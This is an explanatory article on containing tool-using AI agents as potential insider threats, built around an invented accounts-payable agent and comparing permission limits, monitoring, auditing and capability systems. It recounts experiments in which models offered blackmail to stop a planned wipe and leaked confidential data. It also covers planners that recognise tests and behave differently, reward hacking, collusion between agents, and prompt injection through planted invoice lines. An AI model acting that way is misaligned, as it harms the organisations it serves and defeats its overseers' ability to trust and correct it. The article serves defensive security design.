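# Treating a tool-using AI agent as a potential insider threat: permission limits and control measures

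## What does it mean to treat an AI agent as an insider?

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and credentials that let it act. For example, an agent with a login to the accounting system can pay an invoice, while a chatbot can only explain how to. Companies use agents to write code, process expenses and operate business software, and security specialists have begun to call them insiders, a term they normally use for staff.

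An insider threat is harm that someone does with access the organisation legitimately gave them. For example, a finance clerk might send a company payment to a private account. A locked office door can keep out a burglar, but it does not stop a clerk who works there. The harm need not be deliberate, so a clerk who mistypes an account number also counts. An AI agent with working credentials is in the same position as the clerk. Its requests reach the payment system with a valid login, so a defence that looks only for break-ins will let them through.

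An organisation that treats an AI agent as an insider can contain it by restricting what it may do or by overseeing what it does. These two approaches offer different guarantees and have different drawbacks, and the differences matter most when the model planning the agent's actions may itself be hostile.

### How an agent acts

The planner is the model inside the agent that chooses the next action. The runtime is the ordinary software around the planner that runs its tool calls and holds its credentials. A tool is any function that the runtime makes available to the planner, such as searching a mailbox or writing to a database. A credential is anything that proves to another system that the caller may act there, such as a password, key, or access token.

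The two parts work in a loop. The runtime gives the planner its task, a list of the tools and a record of what has happened so far. The planner responds with a proposed call, which names a tool and the values to use with it. The proposal is only text, so nothing has happened outside the model yet. The runtime then attaches a credential and sends the call to the target system, which carries it out or rejects it. The result goes back to the planner as more text, and the loop repeats until the planner reports the task finished or the runtime stops it.

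The running example is an invented company whose agent handles accounts payable, the bills the company owes its suppliers. The agent reads incoming invoices, edits supplier records (which include each supplier's bank details) and releases payments. It releases about 200 payments a day averaging 1,000 euros, for a daily total of about 200,000 euros. For a routine bill, the planner proposes opening the invoice, then looking up or correcting the supplier's record, then releasing the payment. The runtime performs each step with the company's own credentials.

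Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) describes AI agents as planning, chaining actions across several systems and calling tools in sequences that no single person approves step by step. It warns that if an organisation configures its controls badly, an agent without a managed identity and narrow permissions can read or change sensitive data beyond what anyone intended.

How much the agent can do outside its task depends heavily on the credential it uses. Suppose the runtime logs in to the accounting system each morning with an account that can edit every supplier's record. Every call the planner proposes that day then carries that permission, whether or not the current invoice involves those suppliers. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning permission that applies to everything a program does without being granted for each action. The opposing rule is least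 privilege, under which a program or person holds only the permissions its task needs.

The planner in this loop never touches the bank. It writes a request, and other software decides whether to act on it. An organisation can put an enforcement point between the request and the action, meaning a place outside the agent's reach where software allows or refuses each action. A payment ceiling in a settings file doesn't qualify if one of the agent's tools can edit the file. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, traces the need to keep enforcement out of the agent's reach to a rule that security engineers have followed since the 1970s, that a program must not be able to alter or avoid whatever enforces its permissions. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, concludes that the controls on a model's access and actions must sit outside the model.

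### Error, manipulation and hostility

If 1,000 euros goes to the wrong bank account, the financial records will look much the same whatever the cause, but which safeguards could have helped depends on the cause.

The agent may simply have made a mistake, such as misreading a digit or confusing two suppliers with similar names. Such mistakes are unintentional, so the agent does not save them for payments that nobody will check, and it does not cover them up. A company can run the agent on a few thousand old invoices and count the mistakes to get a fair estimate of how many to expect, at least while the invoices stay similar.

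An outsider may instead have manipulated the agent through text that it reads, an attack usually called prompt injection. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, describes it as manipulating a language model by placing harmful instructions in the data it takes in. An invoice comes from outside the company, but the planner receives its wording as text through the same channel as everything else. An outsider could therefore add a line to an invoice instructing the agent to replace the supplier's bank details. Without that line, the same planner would have paid the right account. In this case somebody does have an aim, but that person is outside the company, and the hostile text has to come in through an input that the company can identify.

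The remaining case is an adversarial planner, which may deliberately work against the people it serves even when there is no outside attacker. Such a planner could choose to misdirect a payment although every invoice is genuine and nobody has planted anything in the inputs, so cleaning the inputs does not help.

Experiments give some reason to treat an AI agent as a potential insider threat. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) stress-tested 16 leading models from several developers in hypothetical companies, where they could send emails on their own and read sensitive information. Their instructions contained only harmless business goals. In one scenario, recounted by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a model offered to keep information confidential if the recipient cancelled a wipe due at 5 p.m. Most of the 16 models showed some propensity to blackmail, and in other scenarios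 models leaked confidential information. The experimenters designed these scenarios to put the models under pressure, and they tested models from mid-2025. The results show that a model can act against its own organisation without an attacker's instructions, but they don't measure how often an agent doing ordinary office work would do so.

Some behaviour falls between error and hostility. Hayete Gallot, who heads Microsoft's security business, holds that current models are not malicious, according to *Microsoft* (2026), a report from the German AI site KIberblick. She attributes the problem to models' lack of knowledge of a company's rules and to developers training them to reach goals, which can lead to reward hacking (meeting the measure of success by a route nobody wanted). Even without malice, such a planner may try to get round a safeguard that blocks its task, and the safeguard must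 then hold up much as it would against an adversarial planner.

Many ordinary safeguards depend on the planner's cooperation, which can't be assumed if the planner is hostile. The company may instruct the agent never to change bank details without confirmation by telephone, or ask it to flag suspicious invoices, give a reason for each payment, or keep a log. These safeguards help against error, because a planner that is trying to do the job will try to follow them. They also help somewhat against manipulation, as long as the planner recognises the planted text. A hostile planner can ignore the instruction, flag nothing, invent the reason and leave the payment out of the log.

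Testing is also less reliable when an agent might cause harm deliberately. The error rate in a trial run predicts the error rate in use because mistakes do not depend on who is watching, but deliberate harm might. A planner that behaves well through 5,000 test invoices has shown that it can do the work, but it may have behaved well because it recognized the test.

The model's written reasoning, its "chain of thought", seems to show the planner's intentions. Nadella considers access to it non-negotiable but insufficient, because nobody yet knows how to make what a model writes consistently faithful to what it does. Nadella therefore argues that an organisation should be able to reconstruct how a result came about without relying on the model's own account.

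A company can treat its agent as a potential insider threat without believing that it is hostile. A firm that requires two signatures on large cheques does not suspect every bookkeeper, and insider programmes for human staff rest on similar reasoning. Designers assume hostility to distinguish safeguards that work whatever the agent's goals are from those that work only if it cooperates.

### Permission limits

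Permission limits restrict what the agent can do through its tools. For instance, the invented company could withhold the tool that edits supplier records, or give the runtime a credential that works only for suppliers already on file. Such a limit takes effect before any harm occurs and does not depend on detecting bad intent, because the forbidden call fails whether the planner is honest or hostile. The strength of the resulting guarantee is a question for the theory of permissions.

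Computer security has an older name for such restrictions, "capability limits", which can be confusing because people who work on AI use "capability" to mean skill, as in a model's capability in mathematics. In computer security, a capability is a permission held as a transferable token, which identifies a resource and carries the right to use it in certain ways. The limits discussed here restrict permissions and leave the planner's skill unchanged. Whether a planner can release a payment through the agent's tools depends on whether it has a payment tool, not on how skilled it is.

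The design choices go beyond which tools an agent can use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that memory, tool authorisation and how agents delegate work to one another can either contain an agent's vulnerabilities or amplify them. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) also acknowledges trade-offs in usability, user friction and meaningful transparency.

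### Control measures

Control measures are ways to oversee an agent that the organisation assumes may be hostile. They leave the agent with real authority but ensure that a person or another system can notice or correct any misuse of it.

In trusted monitoring, a model or person that the organisation believes to be reliable reviews the agent's actions and raises alarms. At the invented company, a separate model might compare each proposed payment with its invoice and alert the finance team to any mismatch. Monitoring can cover every payment, but it prevents harm only if the monitor recognises it and somebody acts in time.

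In action editing, a trusted party changes or replaces a proposed action before it takes effect. If the planner proposes a payment to an unfamiliar account, the editor might replace the account number with the one in the signed contract. This requires the editor to know the right action, which is often harder than spotting a wrong one.

Auditing means examining a selection of actions in depth, often after they have taken effect. An accountant might pick ten of the day's 200 payments, call the suppliers and check the contracts, which would be impractical for all 200. The money may already be gone by then, so an audit serves mainly to expose a pattern, recover what it can and prevent further losses.

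Companies commonly group restriction and oversight together. Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) uses "containment" to mean both that an agent's access, like an employee account's, may not exceed its role and purpose, and that an agent may not operate where the organisation cannot monitor it. Combining the two is sensible, but it can obscure which safeguard is providing the protection.

Some harm will get through whatever mix of safeguards a company chooses. Residual risk is the expected or worst-case harm that remains after all safeguards have acted. A company can have a small expected loss and still face a worst case that would ruin it. Adding safeguards reduces either figure less if they share a weakness, because one fault can then defeat several at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Suppose the payment system refuses transfers to accounts missing from the supplier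 records, and the monitor checks payments against the same records. If the agent can edit those records, it can get a fraudulent payment past both safeguards by adding one false entry.

### Microsoft's description of agents as insiders

The insider comparison reached a wide business audience on 19 October 2026, when Microsoft published *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026), by Nadim Abdo, its corporate vice president for identity and network access. The post's summary names two Microsoft products, Microsoft 365 E7 and the security system Project Perception, as the means to contain the risk. In a companion post the same day, Gallot wrote of the "agentic insider". *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports Gallot's post as saying that companies often grant agents too much privilege, that the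 number of agents is growing fast, and that some models will reach a goal in ways nobody intended, including by colluding with other agents. KIberblick quotes a blunter statement from Gallot, that "frontier models, regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted".

The first measures concern identity. Microsoft extended its discovery software to 60 types of agent that run on employees' own machines, and it gives agents identities separate from those of the people who use them. Abdo says a company can then apply a policy to an agent that nobody had originally connected to Microsoft's security tools (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray*). Separate identities are also useful because, if an agent works under an employee's login, the logs cannot show which of the two made a payment, and the company cannot block one without blocking the other.

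Each agent then carries a risk score, which rises as its behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. As the score rises, the agent may lose the ability to change anything but still be able to read. The system can hold high-impact actions until a person approves them, and at the highest scores it isolates or stops the runtime. Permissions last only as long as a single task needs them and never exceed the authority of the person the agent works for. Riley reports that "Guardian Agents", themselves AI agents, investigate changes in the score and can recommend or apply containment, while people keep control of policy and approval rules. In the terms above, the per-task permissions are permission limits and the risk score is monitoring, and Microsoft has linked the two so that a high score reduces the permissions. KIberblick notes that the features differed widely in maturity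 when Microsoft announced them.

Microsoft describes a less hostile insider than the adversarial planner. Nadella recommends treating models as insider risks "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. Microsoft's *Plan your Ignite agenda*, a conference guide from November 2026, likewise lists mistakes, manipulation and compromise. Neither list includes a planner that is hostile of its own accord, though Gallot's remark about collusion comes closest. The omission matters particularly for the risk score, because a planner that hides its purpose may show very little drift. The task-length permissions do not depend in that way on the planner revealing its purpose.

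Microsoft also sells the products it recommends. The conference guide invites customers to build on their existing investment in Microsoft 365 E7, and GitHub Copilot, one of the agents on the discovery list, comes from Microsoft's own GitHub unit. This commercial interest doesn't undermine the classification of an agent as an insider, because the agent holds access given to it by the company that uses it. The interest is a reason for caution about how well the products work, including the claim that a compromised agent cannot switch off monitoring that sits outside its container, since an announcement doesn't test such claims. Nadella bases the general approach on experience that predates the products. Companies have spent decades learning to manage powerful human insiders by establishing their identity, limiting their privileges and logging what they do.

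## How far does experience with human insiders carry over?

Organisations trusted staff with money long before they had computers, and many of their safeguards against betrayal come from bookkeeping. The central one is separation of duties, which splits a task so that nobody can complete it alone. In a purchasing department, one clerk may order goods, a second confirm that they arrived, and a third pay the invoice after comparing it with the order and the delivery note. A clerk who wants to pay a fictitious supplier then needs an accomplice. Two-person approval applies the same idea to a single step. For example, a large payment may go out only after a second person signs it.

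A case from US Secret Service files shows what can happen without such a split. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) describes an accountant whose employer rewarded her good work by making her solely responsible for the accounts of two client companies. She added a fake employee to one client's payroll and used it to pay herself for six years. She took more than $100,000 before her supervisor, who owned the client company, noticed that cash was missing.

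Other safeguards make fraud harder to hide. When job rotation or a compulsory holiday puts someone else in a job, that person may notice entries that only the usual employee could explain. Logs record who did what, and auditors compare them with outside evidence such as bank statements. Tip lines let colleagues, customers and suppliers report a suspicion without going through the suspect's manager. Employers also check applicants' past jobs and criminal records, and the threat of dismissal or prison gives employees a reason not to steal.

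### The Clark-Wilson model

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned separation of duties into a formal rule for computer systems. Military computer security at the time focused on secrecy, or who may read what. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about integrity, meaning that records are correct and change only in proper ways. For example, a payments clerk may be entitled to see a supplier's bank details, but the company worries that the clerk will change them. Their paper led to a workshop that October, which NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* credits with laying a foundation for further work on defining integrity.

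Under the model, people can change important records only through approved programs. Someone must first certify that each program takes the records from one valid state to another. A payment program, for example, must reduce the bank balance and the debt to the supplier by the same amount, or change neither. Separate programs check that the records were valid to begin with. Data from outside, such as an incoming invoice, is untrusted until an approved program converts it into a valid record or rejects it.

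The system stores permissions as triples, each consisting of a user, a program and the records that this user may change with this program. One triple might let Anna use the supplier editor on supplier records, and another might let Ben use the payment program on the payments ledger. A security officer must certify, across the whole list, that no user holds a combination of triples that breaks separation of duties. The system checks each user's identity and refuses any call that is not on the list. Whoever certifies a program may not run it. Every program must log enough for an auditor to reconstruct what it did, and no program can change earlier log entries.

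Companies often need rules more flexible than a fixed list of permissions. A small firm may let both Anna and Ben enter and approve payments, as long as neither approves a payment they entered. Security researchers call this dynamic separation of duty, because what each person may do depends on who has already handled the payment. Nash and Poland describe one such policy that the mechanisms in the US government's security criteria of the time could not implement alone. They also examine a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that enforced a sensible separation of duties but failed the Clark-Wilson rules. A system can therefore provide useful protection without satisfying the formal model.

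The model suits an AI agent because the agent's planner already acts only through tools. The invented company could treat the agent as a user, each tool as an approved program and each invoice as untrusted data. It could then authorise the agent to release payments but not to edit suppliers' bank details. This works only if the tools are narrow enough to certify. Nobody can certify in advance what a general command line will do to the accounts, so the model can't constrain an agent that has one. The model also treats each login as a separate user, so two agents with separate logins formally satisfy the separation-of-duties rule even if the same planner runs both.

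### Evidence from fraud cases

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, asked its certified examiners to describe the largest insider fraud each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 usable cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and the median fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected.

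The other collection belongs to the CERT insider threat centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) count over 3,000 incidents in it, all of which ended with a conviction or a finding of liability. Cummings and colleagues, also at the centre, studied a smaller set in depth: 67 frauds by insiders and 13 by outsiders, mostly in banking and finance. In the 47 insider cases with usable dates, insiders had worked for the organisation for an average of more than five years before starting the fraud, which then went undetected for an average of about 32 months.

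In both collections, people found far more frauds than software did. Tips exposed 43% of ACFE's cases, internal audit 15% and management review 13%, while automated monitoring of transactions exposed 3%. More than half of the tips came from employees. Cummings and colleagues found that audits exposed 41% of their cases and that software was known to have helped detect only 6%, though those cases are well over a decade old.

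Most of the methods in the 80 cases that Cummings and colleagues studied were simple. In 52 cases, the culprit used access that the organisation had granted at some point. Many thefts were small and frequent. Cases that lasted at least 32 months averaged 58 separate thefts, excluding one case with 756 fraudulent acts. Cummings and colleagues warn that such thefts may never reach the amount at which a transaction needs a manager's approval.

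ACFE also compared organisations that had a given safeguard at the time of the fraud with those that did not. All 18 safeguards were associated with smaller median losses, and the table shows six of them.

| Safeguard | Organisations that had it | Median loss with / without | Median duration with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 71% | $84,000 / $186,000 | 10 / 18 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | 49% | $70,000 / $150,000 | 9 / 16 months |
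| Code of conduct | 88% | $100,000 / $200,000 | 12 / 18 months |
| Surprise audits | 44% | $74,000 / $149,000 | 8 / 16 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory holidays | 27% | $65,000 / $128,000 | 8 / 12 months |
| Tip line | 73% | $100,000 / $150,000 | 12 / 17 months |

These figures are associations among detected frauds, so they cannot show how much loss a safeguard prevented. For example, a code of conduct was associated with a 50% smaller median loss, the same as surprise audits, even though a code cannot block a transfer. The smaller loss more likely reflects other differences between organisations with and without a code. ACFE found a code at 95% of organisations with at least 100 employees and at 57% of smaller ones, where every other safeguard was also less common.

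Detection can distort the comparison. Suppose two companies each suffer one fraud of $20,000 and another of $200,000. The first company monitors its transactions and finds both, so its median loss is $110,000. The second finds only the larger fraud, so its median is $200,000. Monitoring appears to have cut losses by 45%, yet both companies lost the same amount. The bias can also run the other way. If two-person approval stopped every simple fraud, only elaborate conspiracies would remain in the data, and companies using it might show larger losses than companies without it.

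Separation of duties is not among ACFE's 18 safeguards, so the survey has no direct comparison for it. The closest evidence comes from the causes that examiners identified. They named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 33% of cases and someone overriding existing controls in another 19%.

A second person is a less reliable check if insiders often work together, and the two collections of cases differ widely on how often they do. ACFE found two or more culprits in 49% of cases, while Cummings and colleagues found collusion in 16%, only one of which involved another insider. Differences in how the cases were selected may explain much of the gap. Nearly half of ACFE's cases involved corruption, such as bribery, which often needs a partner. Cummings and colleagues selected computer-related frauds that almost all ended in a conviction, and they acknowledge that prosecuted cases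 may not be typical. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often a second employee would join in.

### Differences between an employee and an AI agent

Guidance on insider threats is starting to take account of AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has revised its insider threat guide for the first time since 2020. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* reports that the number of AI agents inside companies is growing fast. But safeguards designed for staff rely on assumptions about people, and some of these assumptions are false for AI agents.

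Separation of duties assumes that the second person is independent of the first. A dishonest clerk who needs an accomplice has to approach a colleague, who may refuse or report the approach. Some colleagues do agree. *Insider Threat Study Illicit Cyber Activity in the Banking and Finance Sector* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004) begins with two credit union employees who altered credit reports together for money, using access their jobs gave them. But two copies of one model share weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. If training has left one copy with a hostile aim, the other probably has it too, and neither has to risk recruiting the other. A misleading invoice that fools the first copy may well fool the second. In ACFE's figures, the median loss was $55,000 with one culprit, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more, which suggests how much can be lost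 when a second party stops being a check.

A copy can still catch some mistakes. If one copy misreads a digit by chance, another working from the original invoice may read it correctly. A model from a different developer should share fewer faults, but models often learn from similar text, so a company cannot assume the two will fail independently.

An AI agent can also cause losses faster than a human insider. The frauds in ACFE's survey cost their victims a median of about $9,400 a month. The invented company's agent releases about 200,000 euros a day, so in half a day it could misdirect roughly as much as the median fraud took in a year. An annual audit or a monthly reconciliation of accounts would come far too late. Software, unlike a human approver, can check payments as quickly as the agent proposes them.

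The threat of punishment deters only insiders who have something to lose. In ACFE's cases, 68% of culprits lost their jobs. Organisations referred 54% of cases to the police, and 72% of those referrals led to convictions. A planner has no salary or liberty to protect, and one with fixed weights does not learn from what happened to another agent unless its developer trains it on that example. A threat could also backfire. In the 2025 blackmail experiments, a planned wipe prompted a model to offer to keep a secret, so a company should not assume that the prospect of shutdown makes a planner behave.

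An AI agent also lacks many of the warning signs that employers look for in staff. At least one behavioural red flag preceded or accompanied 84% of the frauds in ACFE's survey. The most common were living beyond one's means (39%) and financial difficulties (29%). Gardner and colleagues list dismissal and resignation as the most frequent sources of stress in the CERT incidents. An agent does not live beyond its means or resign, so a change in its behaviour at work may be the only outward sign.

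In other respects an agent is easier to contain than a person. Employees can plan a fraud where their employer can't hear them, but an agent's text and tool calls pass through the runtime, which can record all of them without relying on the planner. Employers who monitor staff must also respect their privacy, a constraint that Gardner and colleagues emphasize. An agent has no comparable legal claim, although its logs may contain personal data about customers and staff. Even a complete log helps little if nobody examines it. Cummings and colleagues found that investigators were known to have used transaction, database or access logs in only 20% of the cases studied.

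The other advantage is that a company can test a model repeatedly. It can offer the model the equivalent of the same bribe 5,000 times, changing one detail of an invoice at a time and starting each trial from an identical state. A job applicant would remember the earlier attempts, and vetting reveals little about future fraud. Among the culprits in ACFE's survey, 88% had never faced a fraud charge, and most of the background checks that employers had run before hiring came back clean.

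If a planner misdirects payments at a constant rate and passes all of 5,000 independent tests, its true rate is below about 3 in 5,000 with 95% confidence. At 200 payments a day, that still allows roughly one misdirected payment every eight days. The calculation also fails if the planner can detect the tests and behaves differently in them than in real use. When the developer updates the model, the company must test again, because the new version may behave differently, as a new employee given the old employee's login might.

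### Which safeguards carry over

Separation of duties carries over well if the company divides the work between parties that are unlikely to fail together. For example, the agent might propose a change to a supplier's bank details, and a person might confirm it by calling a number that the agent cannot edit. Payment software with fixed rules can also do one half of a task. Giving the halves to two copies of the same model provides some protection against accidental mistakes but very little against a model that is deliberately planning to cause harm.

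Two-person approval needs to be used more selectively with an agent. If a person spends three minutes on each of the agent's 200 daily payments, approval takes ten hours a day. The company could require approval only for new bank details and unusually large sums, but the long-running frauds suggest that an insider can then keep every payment just below the threshold. A limit on the total that any one account can receive in a week would guard against this better than a limit on each payment.

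Logging is more effective with an agent than with staff because the runtime can record everything the agent does at work. Audits still help, but they have to happen daily or even hourly, and the planner must not be able to predict which payments the auditor will pick. Job rotation loses its purpose if the replacement is another copy of the same model. Having a person process one batch of invoices by hand each week, or having a different model take over for a day, comes closer to the independent check that rotation provides among staff.

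Tip lines carry over only partly. In ACFE's survey, 21% of tips came from customers and 11% from suppliers, and suppliers will still complain when they aren't paid. But 55% came from employees, and a company that replaces a whole accounts department with agents loses the colleagues who might have noticed something odd. It could ask the agents to report one another, but this gives little assurance if they run on the same model.

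Vetting an agent has to mean testing it repeatedly. Punishment loses most of its effect on an agent, though contracts and liability can still give its developer and operator reasons to take care. An employer can suspend an agent as it would a clerk, but it should rely only on the agent's loss of access to prevent further harm.

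## What can permission limits guarantee if the planner is hostile?

Removing access works even on an agent that threats cannot deter. Suppose the invented company gives its agent no tool for editing supplier records and no credential for editing them another way. A hostile planner can still propose replacing a supplier's bank details and describe the change as an urgent correction, but it cannot change the record.

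### The guarantee

A forbidden call fails whatever the planner intends, because the software at the enforcement point checks each proposed call only against a record of what the agent may do.

Dongol (2026) sets out a simple version mathematically in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. The enforcement point keeps a set C of the tools the agent currently holds. It allows calls to tools in C and refuses all others. C changes only when input from a trusted source adds tools or reading untrusted text removes them.

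Suppose the record editor is missing from C at the start and no trusted input ever adds it. The planner's requests leave C unchanged, and reading untrusted text can only shrink C, so the editor is still missing after one step. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so every request for the editor fails. This argument doesn't depend on the planner's goals or skill, so it covers a hostile planner as well as an honest one.

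A check that relies on a model's judgement gives weaker assurance than withholding the permission, which blocks every attempt. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, consider a check that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time and point out that an attacker can exploit the other 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a planner that tried 100 times would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

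*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) put two small open models behind fixed rules on what an agent could do and exposed them to prompt injection. Of 156 attacks on each model, 2 succeeded against the smaller one and 12 against the larger. All 14 belonged to the same task, in which the attacker wanted false content in something the agent had permission to write. The success rate depended on how readily each model followed the planted text, but the rules alone determined which attacks could succeed. The attackers were outsiders, but the rules would have refused the same forbidden calls if the model had thought of them itself.

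Permission limits can guarantee only that the planner won't take actions the rules forbid. They don't prevent harm through permitted actions, and they depend on the rules being right. *AgentCap* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls against permissions, is designed to block any call that does not satisfy the configured policy, but it cannot compensate for a policy that permits too much.

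One way to reduce such mistakes is to list what the agent may do and refuse everything else. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommended this because omissions from a list of permitted actions are easier to notice. If the company leaves a legitimate payment off the list, the payment fails and a supplier complains. With a list of forbidden payments, an omission causes no visible failure, and a hostile planner may be the first to find it. The paper also gave the classic statement of the rule of least privilege, mainly as a way to limit damage from accidents and errors. The rule also limits the deliberate harm a hostile planner can do, since it cannot abuse permissions that the company withholds.

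According to *Early Capability Architectures*, Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" for this kind of permission in 1966, in a design for computers that ran many people's programs at once. Each computation had its own list of capabilities, which a supervisor program maintained. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a block of memory, and stated whether the computation could read it, change it or run it as a program. The computation referred to an object by its position in the list, so it could not even name an object that was not there.

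### Conditions for the guarantee

The mathematical argument takes for granted that the enforcement point sees every call and works as described. In a real system, this requires that:

- software checks every access;
- the agent cannot alter the check;
- no other route leads to the same effect;
- the enforcing software is correct.

Saltzer and Schroeder called checking every access "complete mediation" and considered it the main foundation of a protection system. They were wary of software that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. If the company withdraws a permission at noon but the runtime still relies on a check made at nine, the agent keeps the permission. The enforcement point must also identify the caller. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a design in which a trusted platform attaches the agent's identity to each call. An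 agent that could choose its own identity could escape the rules written for it and act under its owner's wider permissions.

A check is also useless if it cannot determine what an action means. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing. A rule against paying new suppliers is easy to apply to a call named "release payment" but hard to apply to a click on the screen. They describe a system that checks the messages the browser sends to the website instead of the clicks, because the messages show what each click was for.

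The check itself needs several layers of protection. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a hardware register that determines which part of the computer's memory a program may use. The register would protect nothing if any program could change it, so the hardware lets only the supervisor program do so. The hardware must also stop ordinary programs from acquiring the supervisor's status while their own code runs. The same problem arises with permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder write that finding out whether a user called O'Hara can read a file requires asking whether O'Hara has access now, can change the access rule, or can change who may change it.

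The company has to ask the same questions about its agent. An agent that cannot add an account to the supplier records may still be able to approve someone else's request to add it. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules on agents' tool calls, explicitly allows the agent to request actions but forbids it to change the policy or issue approvals. Its stated goal is to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

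Other routes to the same effect are easy to overlook. Withholding the record editor achieves little if the agent has a general command line that can reach the supplier database, or if a clerk will change the bank details whenever the agent emails to ask. The agent might also pass the job to another agent with wider permissions. AgentCap addresses this by letting an agent hand on only a narrowed version of its own authority. Researchers usually exclude routes around the enforcement point from their guarantees, as *Lingering Authority* (2026) does in its study of coding agents with an untrusted planner. This is reasonable in a study of permissions, but the company still has to find and close those routes.

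Faults in the enforcing software are hard to find because honest users seldom try to do what they have no permission to do, so normal use rarely exposes them. Saltzer and Schroeder reported that penetration tests on many general-purpose systems had all found ways to get information without authorization, and they advised designers to keep protection mechanisms small enough to inspect line by line. Formal proof now offers stronger assurance for small programs. In Agenra, the core that decides on each call comes with proofs that a computer can check. But a working system also needs software to translate the rules and send approved calls to their destination, and a fault there could still let a forbidden action through.

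If all four conditions hold, a missing permission will stop any planner, but the company can only gather evidence that they hold. That evidence is never complete because, as Saltzer and Schroeder recognised, showing that a system prevents all unauthorised use requires showing that its designers anticipated every threat.

### The confused deputy

A program can misuse a permission without being hostile. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write any file there. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging notes. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the company's bills.

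The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's permissions, and had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use for a particular file. The licence was ambient authority because it applied to every file the compiler opened in that directory.

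Tymshare first added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities each time it opened a file. Hardy preferred capabilities, with the compiler holding one for the statistics file and the user passing it another for the debugging file. Each capability identifies a file and grants permission to write to it, so the compiler no longer uses its own permission to write to a file the user chose.

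Letting a compiler choose between its authorities works only if the compiler is honest, as Hardy's was. A hostile one will choose the stronger authority and overwrite the bills. With capabilities, a hostile compiler can still fill the statistics file with nonsense, but it cannot touch the billing file because nobody has given it a capability for that file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, later proved formally that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary access control.

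The same problem arises with AI agents. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace it to the separation between the user who asks for a task, the model that chooses the action, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. They treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which text with no authority leads the agent to use the user's authority. At the invented company, an outsider who has no right to make payments could write a line in an invoice that leads the agent, which does have that right, to make one.

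### Defences that trust the planner

Some of the strongest defences against planted text assume that the planner is honest. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning). As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains, CaMeL uses two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts particular facts from untrusted material such as an invoice. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

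The interpreter also labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it applies rules that use these labels. Suppose the user asks CaMeL to pay an invoice. The privileged model writes a program that opens the invoice, has the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, and then makes the payment. An instruction planted in the invoice cannot add a step to this program because the privileged model never reads the invoice. It might still lead the quarantined model to return the wrong account number, but that number is labeled as coming from the invoice, so a rule can block the payment.

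This works well against outsiders. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure than several simpler defences, with a fairly modest loss of usefulness, on AgentDojo, a set of tasks that tests agents against planted instructions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) adds a mathematical guarantee for designs of this type that changing data labelled untrusted cannot change any value the system treats as trusted.

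A hostile planner can write the harmful step into the program itself, so it doesn't need planted text. The labels may even help it, because in the rules Nikolaou and colleagues use for their extension of CaMeL, a value that the planner writes directly into the program counts as trusted. A rule that accepts only trusted account numbers would block a number taken from a forged invoice but allow the same number if the planner had written it into the program.

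Dongol's formal definition of security can count an agent as secure even when a hostile planner leaks data. The definition compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that runs the same plan under the same enforcement rules but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it leaks only what the reference agent could also leak. If a hostile planner writes a plan that reads a customer's account number and sends it to an outsider, the reference agent follows the same plan and leaks the same number, so the real agent counts as secure. Dongol avoids this result by assuming a trusted planner, whose correctness the proofs do not cover. The proofs also do not cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, like the one at the invented company, because these agents have no fixed plan to compare.

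CaMeL still provides some protection if the planner is hostile, because the interpreter applies its rules to every program, whoever wrote it. It can still cap payments at 5,000 euros or allow them only to accounts in signed contracts. Nikolaou and colleagues note that such rules can block some unsafe actions even if the model's plan is corrupt. Labels on data from outside the planner also remain useful. If the interpreter marks a customer file as readable only by the finance team, it can refuse to send the contents to anyone else. The quarantined model still has no tools, so it can do harm only through the answers it returns.

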